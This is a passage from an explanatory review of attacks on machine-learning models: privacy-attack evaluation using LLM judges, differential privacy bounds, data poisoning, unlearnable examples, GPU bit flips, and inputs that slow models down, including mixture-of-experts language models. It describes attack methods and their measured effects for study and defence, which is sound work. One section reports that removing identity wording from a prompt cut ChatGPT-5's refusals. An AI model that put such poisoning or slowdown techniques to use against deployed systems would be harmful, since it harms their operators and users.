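
PPA on ResNet18 scores 91.39% by the old test and 28.37% by the new one. The evaluation model's error rates connect the two figures. Out of 10,000 reconstructions, Gemini's verdicts give 2,837 successes and 7,163 failures. The evaluation model rejects 5.32% of the successes, which leaves 2,686 accepted. It also accepts 90.09% of the failures, or 6,453. The total is 9,139, or 91.39%. (The published table gives the acceptance rate for successes as 94.58%, evidently a misprint for 94.68%.)

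Only 29.4% of the accepted images show the target, compared with 28.4% of all the images. The evaluation model's approval therefore carries almost no information in this set-up. A selection of the others shows how much the gap varies:

| Attack and target network | Private data | Public data | Old test | New test | Failures the old test accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
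| PPA, MaxViT | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 79.48% | 30.19% | 77.16% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% | 41.33% |
| PPA, ResNest101 | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ | 81.98% | 74.58% | 61.07% |

IFGMI is a later attack that also searches the generator's intermediate features. MetFaces is a dataset of faces from works of art. In the PLGMI row, the old test accepted 98.46% of successes and a slightly higher percentage of failures.

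Inversion remains a threat, although no attack reached 80% on the new test. When the public photographs also came from CelebA, 66% to 80% of the reconstructions from attacks on CelebA networks showed the right person.

The old test can also rank networks and defences wrongly. It makes MaxViT look safer than ResNet18, while the new test rates MaxViT as slightly less safe. Transfer learning cut PPA's old score on a ResNet101 from 84.69% to 34.17%, but its new score only from 28.68% to 25.09%. RoLSS, a defence that removes some of the network's shortcut connections, did worse than transfer learning on the old test, at 43.47%, but better on the new one, at 19.46%. Ho and colleagues suggest that the defences make adversarial patterns less likely to transfer to the evaluation model. If so, part of the protection reported in the previous section's tables, which use evaluation models, may reflect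 fewer false positives rather than less leakage.

### Errors and refusals of the new judge

On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered "yes" for 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching ones. Reconstructions are harder to judge. Four people labelled 300 of them, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted and 22.88% of those that people rejected. A separate table lists the second rate as 15.13%, with no explanation for the difference.

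These errors could matter a lot when true successes are rare. If they applied to PPA on ResNet18, a "yes" rate of 28.37% would imply a true success rate of about 8% to 17%. But the error rate varies between set-ups. Gemini accepted 1.56% of the images in the MetFaces set-up, so it can't have wrongly accepted 15% or more there.

Measured against human labels, the old test's false-positive rate was 43.70%, far below the 90% in the worked case. The mix of attacks and the removal of disputed images may explain some of the difference. There is strong evidence that the old test inflates success rates, but the size of the inflation is less certain.

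ChatGPT-5 refused the task for about 80% of matching pairs and 77% of non-matching ones, too many to calculate a usable success rate. After Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, refusals fell below 2%, and it accepted 95.19% of matching pairs and 5.57% of the others. Phrasing also affects Gemini's results. Three versions of the question gave an average of 29.19%, with a standard deviation of 3.21 points. Differences of a few points between attacks therefore mean little unless the attacks are tested with the same prompt.

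### Likenesses and individual training images

Both tests measure whether an image shows the right person, but not how much of the training set an attack has recovered, so a thousand copies of one good likeness would score 100% on either.

Wen and colleagues define data reconstruction as producing a dataset of the same size as the private one. The attacker may generate more images and choose among them, but may not compare them with the private data to do so. Without these limits, an attacker could output every possible image and claim to have recovered everything.

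They measure the result at two levels. FID compares the two datasets as a whole. At the level of single images, each reconstruction is paired with the closest training image, which gives two numbers:

average distance = the mean distance between each reconstruction and its closest training image

coverage = (training images that are closest to at least one reconstruction) / (all training images)

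If an attack on five photographs returns five near-copies of one of them, the average distance is almost zero, but the coverage is only 20%.

Coverage can be misleading because every image has a closest match, however poor. With 1,000 training images, seven of the ten attacks that Wen and colleagues tested had 100% coverage, including the 2015 pixel search, which performed poorly. Images are matched only within a class, and each class appears to have had only one photograph at that size. With 20,000 training images, PLGMI's coverage was between 14% and 19%, depending on the distance measure used. None of the ten attacks recovered a training set exactly.

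Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, combine distance and coverage in one score, the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS). Each reconstruction again counts only towards its closest training image. In the version for the best reconstructions,

DDCS = (1/N) · the sum, over matched training images, of 1/(smallest distance + c)

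where N is the number of training images and c is a constant that stops tiny distances from dominating. Unmatched images add zero. With five training images, c = 1 and two matches at distances 1 and 3, the score is (1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 0.15. Repeating a reconstruction leaves this score unchanged, while it can make FID worse even though the attacker has lost nothing.

On a VGG16 network trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people, PPA scored 97.67% on the standard test but only 0.32 on a separate measure of coverage. Improving the generator raised coverage to 0.39 but left the test score unchanged. Li and colleagues found that most training images had no match, and suggest that developers could use the matches to find and protect vulnerable images.

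The person in an unmatched photograph may still be exposed. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of someone, one reconstruction can match only one of them, but it exposes the person in both.

### Memorisation

A network that remembers individual records ought to be easier to reconstruct them from. Wen and colleagues use a standard definition of how strongly a network memorises a record (x, y):

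memorisation = P(label x correctly after training with it) − P(label x correctly after training without it)

If networks trained with a photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 40% of the time, its memorisation score is 0.55. On CelebA, the average score fell from 1.000 with 1,000 training images to 0.301 with 20,000.

FID showed no consistent link between memorisation and successful reconstruction. As memorisation fell, GMI's results improved but DeepDream's got worse. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o as the judge. For each of 1,000 photographs, they gave it reconstructions from networks trained on six different amounts of data, and it picked the closest one. They queried it five times to decide each vote.

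For PLGMI, the network trained on 1,000 images received 325 votes and the one trained on 20,000 received 68, while equal performance would have given each network about 167. Votes also fell overall as the training set grew for GMI and KEDMI, though not steadily. When the target was a Swin transformer, the network trained on the smallest set received only 101 votes, while the one trained on 2,000 images received 435.

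Wen and colleagues conclude that memorisation and reconstruction are strongly correlated, but their experiment does not isolate memorisation as the cause. They also varied the number of photographs per person, and an attack that aims for a typical face will come closer to a particular photograph when there are few others of that person. In addition, they chose the candidate images by comparing them with the private photographs, which an attacker is not allowed to do under their own definition.

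Planting a mark in the training data gives more direct evidence that some attacks extract information from the model. Wen and colleagues trained a network on faces, some of which had a black square in the corner. GMI and DeepInversion reproduced the square, but an attack that trains a decoder on the target model's outputs did not, even when the decoder's training images included the square.

### Differential privacy and the informed attacker

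All these measurements concern particular attacks, and a better attack might recover more. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The usual way to achieve this in a neural network is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each training step works as follows:

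1. Draw a random batch that includes each record with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record, and shrink any gradient longer than C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add the gradients together, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each entry, and update the weights.

Shrinking limits one record's influence, and the noise hides what remains. After T steps, ε is roughly q√(T · log(1/δ))/σ, so doubling the noise halves ε but usually lowers the network's accuracy.

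In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied what this guarantee means for reconstruction. Their informed attacker knows the training algorithm, the finished weights and every training record except one. Someone who knows the average of 100 salaries and 99 of them can calculate the last one exactly, and the same kind of calculation recovers the missing record from some simple models.

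For neural networks, the attacker trains many models, each on the known records plus one substitute, then trains another network to predict the substitute from a model's weights. The attack recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained without differential privacy, but failed when the attacker did not know the classifier's random starting weights.

A guarantee against this attacker also covers weaker ones. Let κ be the chance of reconstructing the record accurately enough by the best possible guess made without the model. Balle and colleagues proved that, if δ = 0,

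chance of success with the model ≤ κ · e^ε

Suppose the record is a random four-digit PIN, so κ = 1/10,000. With ε = 2, an attacker can succeed at most about 0.074% of the time. If the attacker has already narrowed the PIN down to two equally likely values, κ is 1/2 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A success probability therefore means little without the baseline, as *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) also points out.

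DP-SGD has δ above zero and needs a different formula. When every step uses all the data, the chance of success is at most

exp( −( √log(1/κ) − √(T/(2σ²)) )² )

as long as the first square root is larger than the second. For the PIN, with 100 steps and σ = 10, this comes to about 0.44%.

These bounds explain why a large ε can protect against reconstruction even though it offers little protection against membership inference. An attacker reconstructing a photograph must choose among vastly more possibilities than the two in membership inference. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) gave the attacker every noisy gradient from training. The best attack in their initial comparison began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

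They then derived a tighter upper bound and an attack that closely matched it. Reconstruction could succeed at markedly different rates in training runs with the same ε and δ, so a developer worried about it should calculate that risk directly.

A newer method bounds the attacker's average error instead of the chance of success. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) first limit how many bits of information training can reveal about a record, then calculate the minimum error from that limit. Suppose a record consists of 100 independent, normally distributed values with equal variance, and training reveals at most 50 bits. The attacker's typical error is then at least 2^(−50/100), or 71%, of the error of the best guess made without the model.

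The bounds remained informative on four image datasets, even at some values of ε above 10, which are usually considered weak privacy. The guarantee covers the average record, so an unusual record could be easier to reconstruct. It also assumes that records are independent, which is false when a dataset contains several photographs of the same employee.

### Auditing the guarantee

An audit adds a lower bound on leakage to these upper bounds. Auditors generally use membership inference, because the best such attacks can come close to the theoretical limit when the auditor sees every noisy gradient. An auditor who sees only the finished model may find much less leakage, and random starting weights make the estimate even looser.

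Reconstruction attacks can also test a claimed ε. Suppose a developer claims ε = 2 with δ = 0, and an auditor trains 100 models, each with a different random four-digit PIN hidden in one record. If an attack recovers five of the PINs, its success rate is 500 times the 1/10,000 chance of guessing one. The claim is false, because ε would have to be at least log(500), or about 6.2, before any correction for sampling error.

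### Why differential privacy does not hide a class

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that differential privacy did little to stop their inversion attack. Even at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, the attack did better than filling in the missing parts of an image from public data alone. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 sometimes helped the attacker.

This does not contradict the reconstruction bounds, which limit what an attacker can learn about one unknown record. Zhang and colleagues' attack instead targeted the typical appearance of a class. Their private data contained 34,265 images of five handwritten digits, or nearly 7,000 per digit. Removing one image of an 8 barely changes what the network learns about 8s, so differential privacy allows the network to learn their general shape. The attack's success rates came from an evaluation model and may be inflated, but this explanation doesn't depend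 on the exact figures.

A face recogniser learns an employee's likeness from all of her photographs, so a differential privacy guarantee for single photographs protects her likeness much less than it protects any one photograph. If δ is zero, removing one photograph can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but removing seven can change it by a factor of up to e^(7ε). At ε = 1, the limit rises from 2.7 to about 1,100.

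The developer could instead apply the guarantee to all of an employee's photographs together, but a guarantee strict enough to hide her face would also stop the door system from recognising her. Suppose a network trained without her photographs has a 0.1% chance of learning to recognise her. With ε = 1 for the whole set, adding her photographs can raise that chance to at most about 0.27%.

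## The two meanings of "availability attack", and attacks through training data

Researchers use "availability attack" to mean either making a model wrong so often that it is useless or making it slow or costly to run. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, count a higher error rate as a violation of availability. Gu and colleagues use the term for attacks that raise the cost or delay of an answer. Vassilev and colleagues apply NIST's test of timely and reliable access, which covers both meanings because a model must be fast enough and accurate enough to pass.

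### Unavailable or merely wrong

A model that answers every input wrongly still responds on time, so its failure could also count as a loss of integrity. If an attacker wants to ruin the model, every wrong answer serves that goal, which is enough to meet NIST's definition of an integrity attack. In practice, the taxonomy separates availability attacks from integrity attacks by how many inputs they affect.

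The difference between an availability attack and targeted poisoning is a matter of degree. Muñoz-González and colleagues made a digit classifier misread 8s as 3s by poisoning less than 4% of its training data. The error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the other digits hardly changed. They call this an availability attack aimed at one class, though it looks more like NIST's targeted poisoning. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the total, made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. The classifier was then useless for detecting trucks, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because only about 3% of the examples were trucks.

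A classifier that is always wrong can still be useful. If a spam filter misjudged every message, reversing its answers would make it perfectly accurate. A classifier is useless when its answers give no information about the input, which means an accuracy of about 50% with two equally common classes and 10% with ten.

Both kinds of availability attack differ from flooding a server with requests. A flood uses up bandwidth or connections through volume, so operators limit request rates, filter traffic and add capacity. A latency attack can pass those limits because it needs only one ordinary-looking request. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks that give a text-matching routine an input it handles extremely slowly. A poisoned model causes harm without any malicious requests. Extra servers would only run the same bad model, and the damage lasts until the developer retrains it on clean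 data or restores an earlier version.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Indiscriminate poisoning adds harmful records to the training data to lower a model's accuracy in general. (Other poisoning leaves accuracy alone and raises energy use, as *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes.) The attacker's problem has two levels:

choose P to maximise L(V; θ*), where θ* minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

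Here D is the clean training data, P is the poison, V is a separate set of clean examples, and L is the average loss on a set. The attacker picks P, and the developer trains on D and P together. The attacker wants the resulting weights θ* to have a high average loss on V.

Suppose a model has one weight and always predicts that weight's value, so training sets it to the average of the data. If 100 clean records average 10, an attacker can lower the prediction to 0 by adding three records of about −333 each. If the developer rejects values outside the range 0 to 20, three added records can lower it only to about 9.7.

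This attack is easy because a formula gives θ*. Logistic regression has no such formula, but its best weights lie where the gradient is zero, and the attacker can use that condition to calculate how the weights shift when a poisoned record changes. This calculation is harder for a deep network, which has many possible solutions and often stops training before the gradient reaches zero. The exact calculation also needs a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. Retraining the network after each small change to the poison, instead of calculating the shift, would take far too long.

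Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this by running the training steps backwards to find how each poisoned record had affected the result. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, estimated the effect from second derivatives without building the whole table of them, and trained a second network to produce all the poison at once. Their attack, TGDA, took 75 hours against a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, while the 2017 method took 2,153 hours.

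### How much accuracy poisoning costs

The 2017 attack worked well on small problems. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam filters and 25% for a small neural network. But these filters learned from only 100 emails. When the researchers added 10 poisoned digits to 1,000 clean ones, a convolutional network's error hardly changed, while logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3%.

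Larger training sets were harder to poison. In the 2022 tests on the full MNIST set, poison equal to 3% of the clean data lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points with the 2017 method and 1.11 points with TGDA. Simply giving records wrong labels lowered it by 0.01 points.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoided the two-level problem with an attack called Gradient Canceling. They first damaged a trained network's weights directly, to get bad weights θ′, and then looked for poison that would make training settle there:

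g(D; θ′) + s · g(P; θ′) = 0

Here g is the average gradient of the loss on a set, and s is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. When the two terms cancel, gradient descent has no reason to leave θ′. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | TGDA, s = 3% | Gradient Canceling, s = 3% | s = 10% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
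| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

The same equation shows when poisoning cannot reach a particular θ′. In two-class logistic regression, the clean data may pull the weights away from θ′, and each poisoned record can offset only a limited amount of that pull. Measured as the product of θ′ and the gradient, the limit is about 0.28 per poisoned record. If the clean data's pull averages 0.14 per record, the attacker needs at least one poisoned record for every two clean ones, whatever algorithm they use. For deep networks, meeting a similar bound is necessary but may not be enough to reach θ′. A smaller share of poisoned records can still do damage, as the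 table shows, but it cannot produce that exact θ′.

These attacks also weaken when the poison has to look normal. Limiting pixel values to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy loss for the MNIST convolutional network at 3% poison from 9.55 points to 5.87. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked networks in which the developer trains only the last layer and keeps the rest fixed. Poisoning at 3% reduced accuracy by 29.54 points when the last layer used the same dataset as the earlier training, and by 39.35 when it used a new one. The poisoned images were visibly meaningless. When they had to resemble real photographs, the same attack reduced accuracy by 2.50 and 4.40 points, respectively.

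The attackers in all three studies by Lu's group knew the training data and the network. Even so, ResNet-18 trained with 3% poison correctly classified about 81% of images in a ten-class task. This was a serious loss of accuracy, but the network was still useful.

### Data checks and certified bounds

According to Vassilev and colleagues, ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal availability poisoning, because the drop in accuracy is large. The developer needs trusted test data and should check each class separately, since the truck attack left overall accuracy unchanged. These tests find the problem only after training, so developers also screen the data beforehand. One method leaves out any record that lowers accuracy when added, and others remove outliers.

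A defence called Sever removes the records whose gradients stand out most. Against Gradient Canceling at 3%, it cut the MNIST convolutional network's loss from 9.55 points to 5.55. When the attacker kept pixels within the normal range, Sever cut the loss only from 5.87 points to 4.36. A tester who tried only the poison with unrestricted pixels would conclude that Sever prevents 4 points of loss, though it prevents only about 1.5 when the pixels stay in range.

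Certificates against poisoning are proven limits on what any allowed change to the training data can do. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. Each added record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has 700 votes and the runner-up 400, an attacker needs at least 150 added records to force a tie.

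The vote lowers accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. With 1,200 parts, the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.13% to 95.53% even without an attack. Gradient Canceling with 0.8% poison lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only 2.77 points, so in this case the defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The certificate is still useful against stronger attacks that nobody has found yet.

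Other certificates cover ordinary training without a vote. They track the range of weights that poisoning could produce after each step, much as interval bounds track the values inside a network. These ranges can become so wide that they guarantee nothing. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the changes to the data, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. Its exact solution gives the worst allowed attack and a proof that no other allowed attack does more damage. The problem is harder than verifying a finished network because the weights are also unknown, and the demonstrations cover only small linear models. The proof also applies only to one random seed and one order of the training data.

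### Unlearnable examples

Data owners can use poisoning to stop others from training on their data. Before publishing photographs, the owner adds a faint change to each one, so that a network trained on them does badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples. A common method, error-minimising noise, solves

minimise, over θ and every δᵢ, the average of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

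This makes the training images easier to classify because the noise comes to predict the label, so the network can learn the noise instead of the content. If every cat photograph carried one faint pattern and every dog photograph another, a network could tell them apart without learning what either animal looks like. Ordinary test photographs lack the patterns, so this shortcut fails on them. In the 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, the noise had much less effect when the layers that extract features were already fixed and could not learn the shortcut, which fits this explanation.

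The owner cannot alter the photographs again after publishing them, but the trainer can choose a countermeasure later. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) tests protected images against adversarial training, three data-augmentation methods, and JPEG compression, which discards faint detail. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) finds that existing methods had limited resistance to five countermeasures on CIFAR-10, and reports that a new method did better than 12 earlier ones.

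*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its protected images reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the originals. A model with that accuracy has still learned a great deal from data meant to prevent learning, though the paper describes it as largely unusable. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unprotected data, so the protective noise may not account for the whole gap.

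Protection also depends on the trainer's other data, because someone with enough unaltered photographs of the same classes can learn from those. Lu and colleagues (2022) mention critics who say that unlearnable examples give "a false sense of security". A fair test would be to train networks on the protected data with every known countermeasure and report the highest accuracy any of them reached.

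### Flipped bits in the weights

An attacker can also ruin a trained model by changing its weights in memory. Many networks store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent that sets its scale, and ten for its digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and dominates everything the network computes from it. The same weight would change by only about 0.00003 if the attacker flipped the last digit bit instead.

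An earlier study, Terminal Brain Damage, simulated such changes and found that one flipped bit could reduce accuracy by up to 99% and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. Rowhammer attacks can cause real flips. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can make charge leak from nearby rows until a bit changes.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor that the attacker and victim used in turn, with error correction switched off. They found eight bits that flipped and tried four of them on five ImageNet classifiers. Two hit the top exponent bit, and either one cut every classifier's accuracy to 0.12% or less, about as accurate as guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other two changed mantissa bits and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1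 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 placements of each model in memory. But for one of the damaging flips, eight placements were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights. The researchers saw no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Error correction repairs single flipped bits and stopped this attack, but it slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flips on an A6000 to gain system privileges. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then raised the number of flips per gigabyte on the A6000 from 16 to 114,488, and reached 377,552 on an A5000. At these rates, two or three flips sometimes land in the same small block of memory. Error correction can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and it may miss three or correct them wrongly.

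With error correction on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the processor until a reset. This took the model offline, as in ordinary denial of service, rather than making it inaccurate or slow. The researchers also gained system privileges with error correction on.

A checksum, a short number computed from all the weights, can reveal a flipped bit. The operator records it when loading the model and recomputes it at intervals. The check has to read the copy in the graphics processor's memory, because the file on disk is unchanged. A flipped bit can still do harm until the next check. Lin and colleagues mentioned checksums in 2025 as a published defence but did not measure how well they work. Nvidia processors also count the errors they correct, so a sudden rise may give early warning. Running a few inputs with known answers takes less time than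 computing a checksum and would expose a flip that sends accuracy to 0.1%, but it could miss one that affects only a single class.

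## Inputs that make a network slow or costly

The simplest networks do the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size, but in many deployed systems the work at some stage depends on what the input contains. A latency attack increases that work with an input that still looks ordinary. The attacker does this by increasing the number of items that one stage passes to the next, such as words, candidate objects or reasoning steps. Gu and colleagues call this mechanism intermediate-work amplification.

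The bottleneck (what makes a computation slow or resource-intensive) is separate from the delivery channel (how the attacker reaches it). A translation model takes longer to write a long output whether the attacker sent a crafted sentence, poisoned the training data or altered the weights. A limit on output length would cap the running time in all three cases, but inspecting the inputs would help only in the first.

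The usual measure of success is the amplification factor, the cost of an attacked input divided by the cost of comparable ordinary inputs. It can describe one stage or the whole system, and the two figures can be far apart. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it k times slower, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

1 + f(k − 1)

as long as nothing else changes. A stage that takes 5% of the time and becomes 100 times slower makes the system about six times slower.

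### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, designed inputs that soak up energy and time. They exploited two bottlenecks.

On some specialised chips, an input can make a network use more energy by reducing activation sparsity, the share of the network's internal values that are zero. These chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and ReLU produces many zeros. Suppose a layer outputs 1,000 values, 600 of them zero, and the next layer multiplies each value by 100 weights. A chip that skips zeros does 40,000 multiplications instead of 100,000. An input that leaves only 300 zeros raises this to 70,000.

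The other bottleneck is the length of text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one letter wrong, although the number of characters is the same. A translation model also writes its output one token at a time, so an input that produces a long translation takes more computation.

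To find expensive inputs, the researchers used a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a pool of random sentences.
2. Run each one and record its cost.
3. Keep the most expensive 10%, join parts of different sentences together, and change some words at random.
4. Repeat with the new pool.

With white-box access, the attacker estimates the cost from the network's internal values. Without it, measured time or energy is enough. The table shows white-box results on a graphics processor, as multiples of the cost of natural text of the same length:

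| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 50 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German, 2016 | 15 | 1.6 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
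| English to German, 2018 | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

The often-quoted factor of 30 therefore fits some translation models but not language models in general. Random text also took a lot of computation, so an operator can have part of this problem without an attacker. Sponge examples made for one translation model slowed others by factors of only 1.6 to 3.3 on the same kind of processor.

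The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, using only its response times. The slowest 50-character input took 6 seconds, 6,000 times the average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters, which probably explains much of the delay.

The factor is so large partly because the baseline is very low. The open translation models in the same study took 0.05 to 0.31 seconds for ordinary text on a graphics processor, and the researchers suspected that Azure was caching some answers. A 6-second response would take 60 times as long as a baseline of 0.1 seconds.

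Image classifiers were much harder to slow down. They usually resize every image to fixed dimensions and output a fixed number of scores, so an attacker can only target sparsity. On a simulated zero-skipping chip, processing sponge images took 1% to 3% more energy than processing ordinary photographs. On real graphics processors, the difference was too small to measure reliably.

The attack could not have raised energy use much further. For ResNet-18, ordinary photographs already used 87.1% of the energy they would have used on a chip that skipped no computations, so even an image that produced no zeros could raise energy use by only about 15%.

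Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, tried to reproduce the sponge-example results as a baseline for their own method but could not. They note that the complete code was not public, so their failure is weak evidence against the original figures. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, tried the sponge-example method on YOLO, a popular object detector, without success. Most of YOLO's internal values were already non-zero, so there was almost no saving from zeros to remove.

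Spiking networks compute with brief pulses and save energy when few pulses occur, so an attacker can raise their energy use by triggering more pulses. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Gu and colleagues report an attack that increased pulse-driven operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while preserving at least 98% of predictions. But crafting one input for a gesture-recognition network took about four minutes, too long for a live stream. A single pattern applied to every input avoids this delay, but it increased operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24 and preserved 73% to 91% of predictions.

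### Early exits

A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers and saves time by stopping at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. A typical photograph may need only a few layers, while an unusual one goes through all of them.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, developed an attack called DeepSloth that keeps every exit uncertain. Ordinary adversarial examples don't do this, because they tend to make the network confidently wrong, and a confident wrong answer also triggers an exit. When the researchers aimed PGD at all the exits of one network, it stopped sooner than usual. DeepSloth instead minimises

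the sum, over all early exits i, of L(Fᵢ(x + δ), u), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here Fᵢ gives the class probabilities at exit i, and the target u assigns every class the same probability. With ten classes, a successful attack pushes the confidence at each exit towards 10%, far below a useful threshold.

The researchers measured the effect using a metric called efficacy, which is near 1 if most inputs exit almost immediately and 0 if none exits early. If half the inputs stop after 20% of the computation and the rest use all of it, efficacy is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. DeepSloth cut the efficacy of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.01.

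The attack also cut accuracy from 88% to 13%, which an operator who monitors accuracy would notice. A variant that slightly favoured the correct class at each exit avoided most of this loss, keeping accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02.

The paper reports that the attack amplifies latency by 1.5 to 5 times, but this figure comes from a test in which a small device runs the first part of a network and sends uncertain images to the cloud. Each trip takes about 11 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the share of images sent from 5% to 96% and the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, the share rose from 67% to 99.97% and the average delay from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds.

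The headline figure compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker takes to craft each image. The increase was about 22-fold over the normal delay on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. These delays cover only the trip to the cloud, so the total response time, which also includes computation, would rise by a smaller factor.

DeepSloth can work without access to the target's weights, though less well. Images crafted on a different type of multi-exit network lowered the VGG-16 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63. On SkipNet, which skips layers instead of exiting early, they reduced the average saving in computation from about 50% to 32%.

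Gu and colleagues describe related attacks on other designs that save computation. Some image networks divide a picture into patches and drop the less important ones. The DeSparsify attack forced these networks to keep every patch, which raised computation by 44% to 100% without changing the prediction.

Mixture-of-experts language models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which may run on separate processors. RepetitionCurse uses prompts that send all the tokens to the same experts. Some processors then have long queues while others sit idle, which slows the response even if the total amount of arithmetic stays the same. Mixtral-8x7B took 3.06 times as long to respond.

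### False objects in a detector

An object detector proposes thousands of boxes, often several around the same object. It first drops the boxes with low confidence. A procedure called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates:

1. Sort the remaining boxes by confidence.
2. Keep the top box and discard any other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold.
3. Repeat with the boxes that are left.

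Overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share an area of 80 and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. With a common threshold of 0.45, NMS discards the less confident box.

NMS takes longest when no boxes overlap enough to be duplicates. With n boxes, the first round makes n − 1 comparisons, the second makes n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. An ordinary image with 28 candidate boxes needs at most 378 comparisons, while one with 24,000 needs up to 288 million. (Shapira and colleagues call this growth factorial, but the sum is quadratic.)

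Phantom Sponges uses a single perturbation that works on every frame of a video. The perturbation is optimised to raise the confidence of false boxes, shrink those boxes so that fewer overlap, and preserve the detections of real objects. Raising the confidence of false boxes conflicts with preserving real detections. A milder setting sent 9,000 boxes to NMS, increased total processing time by 45% and preserved 77% of the original detections. The strongest setting sent 19,200 boxes but preserved only 18% of the detections.

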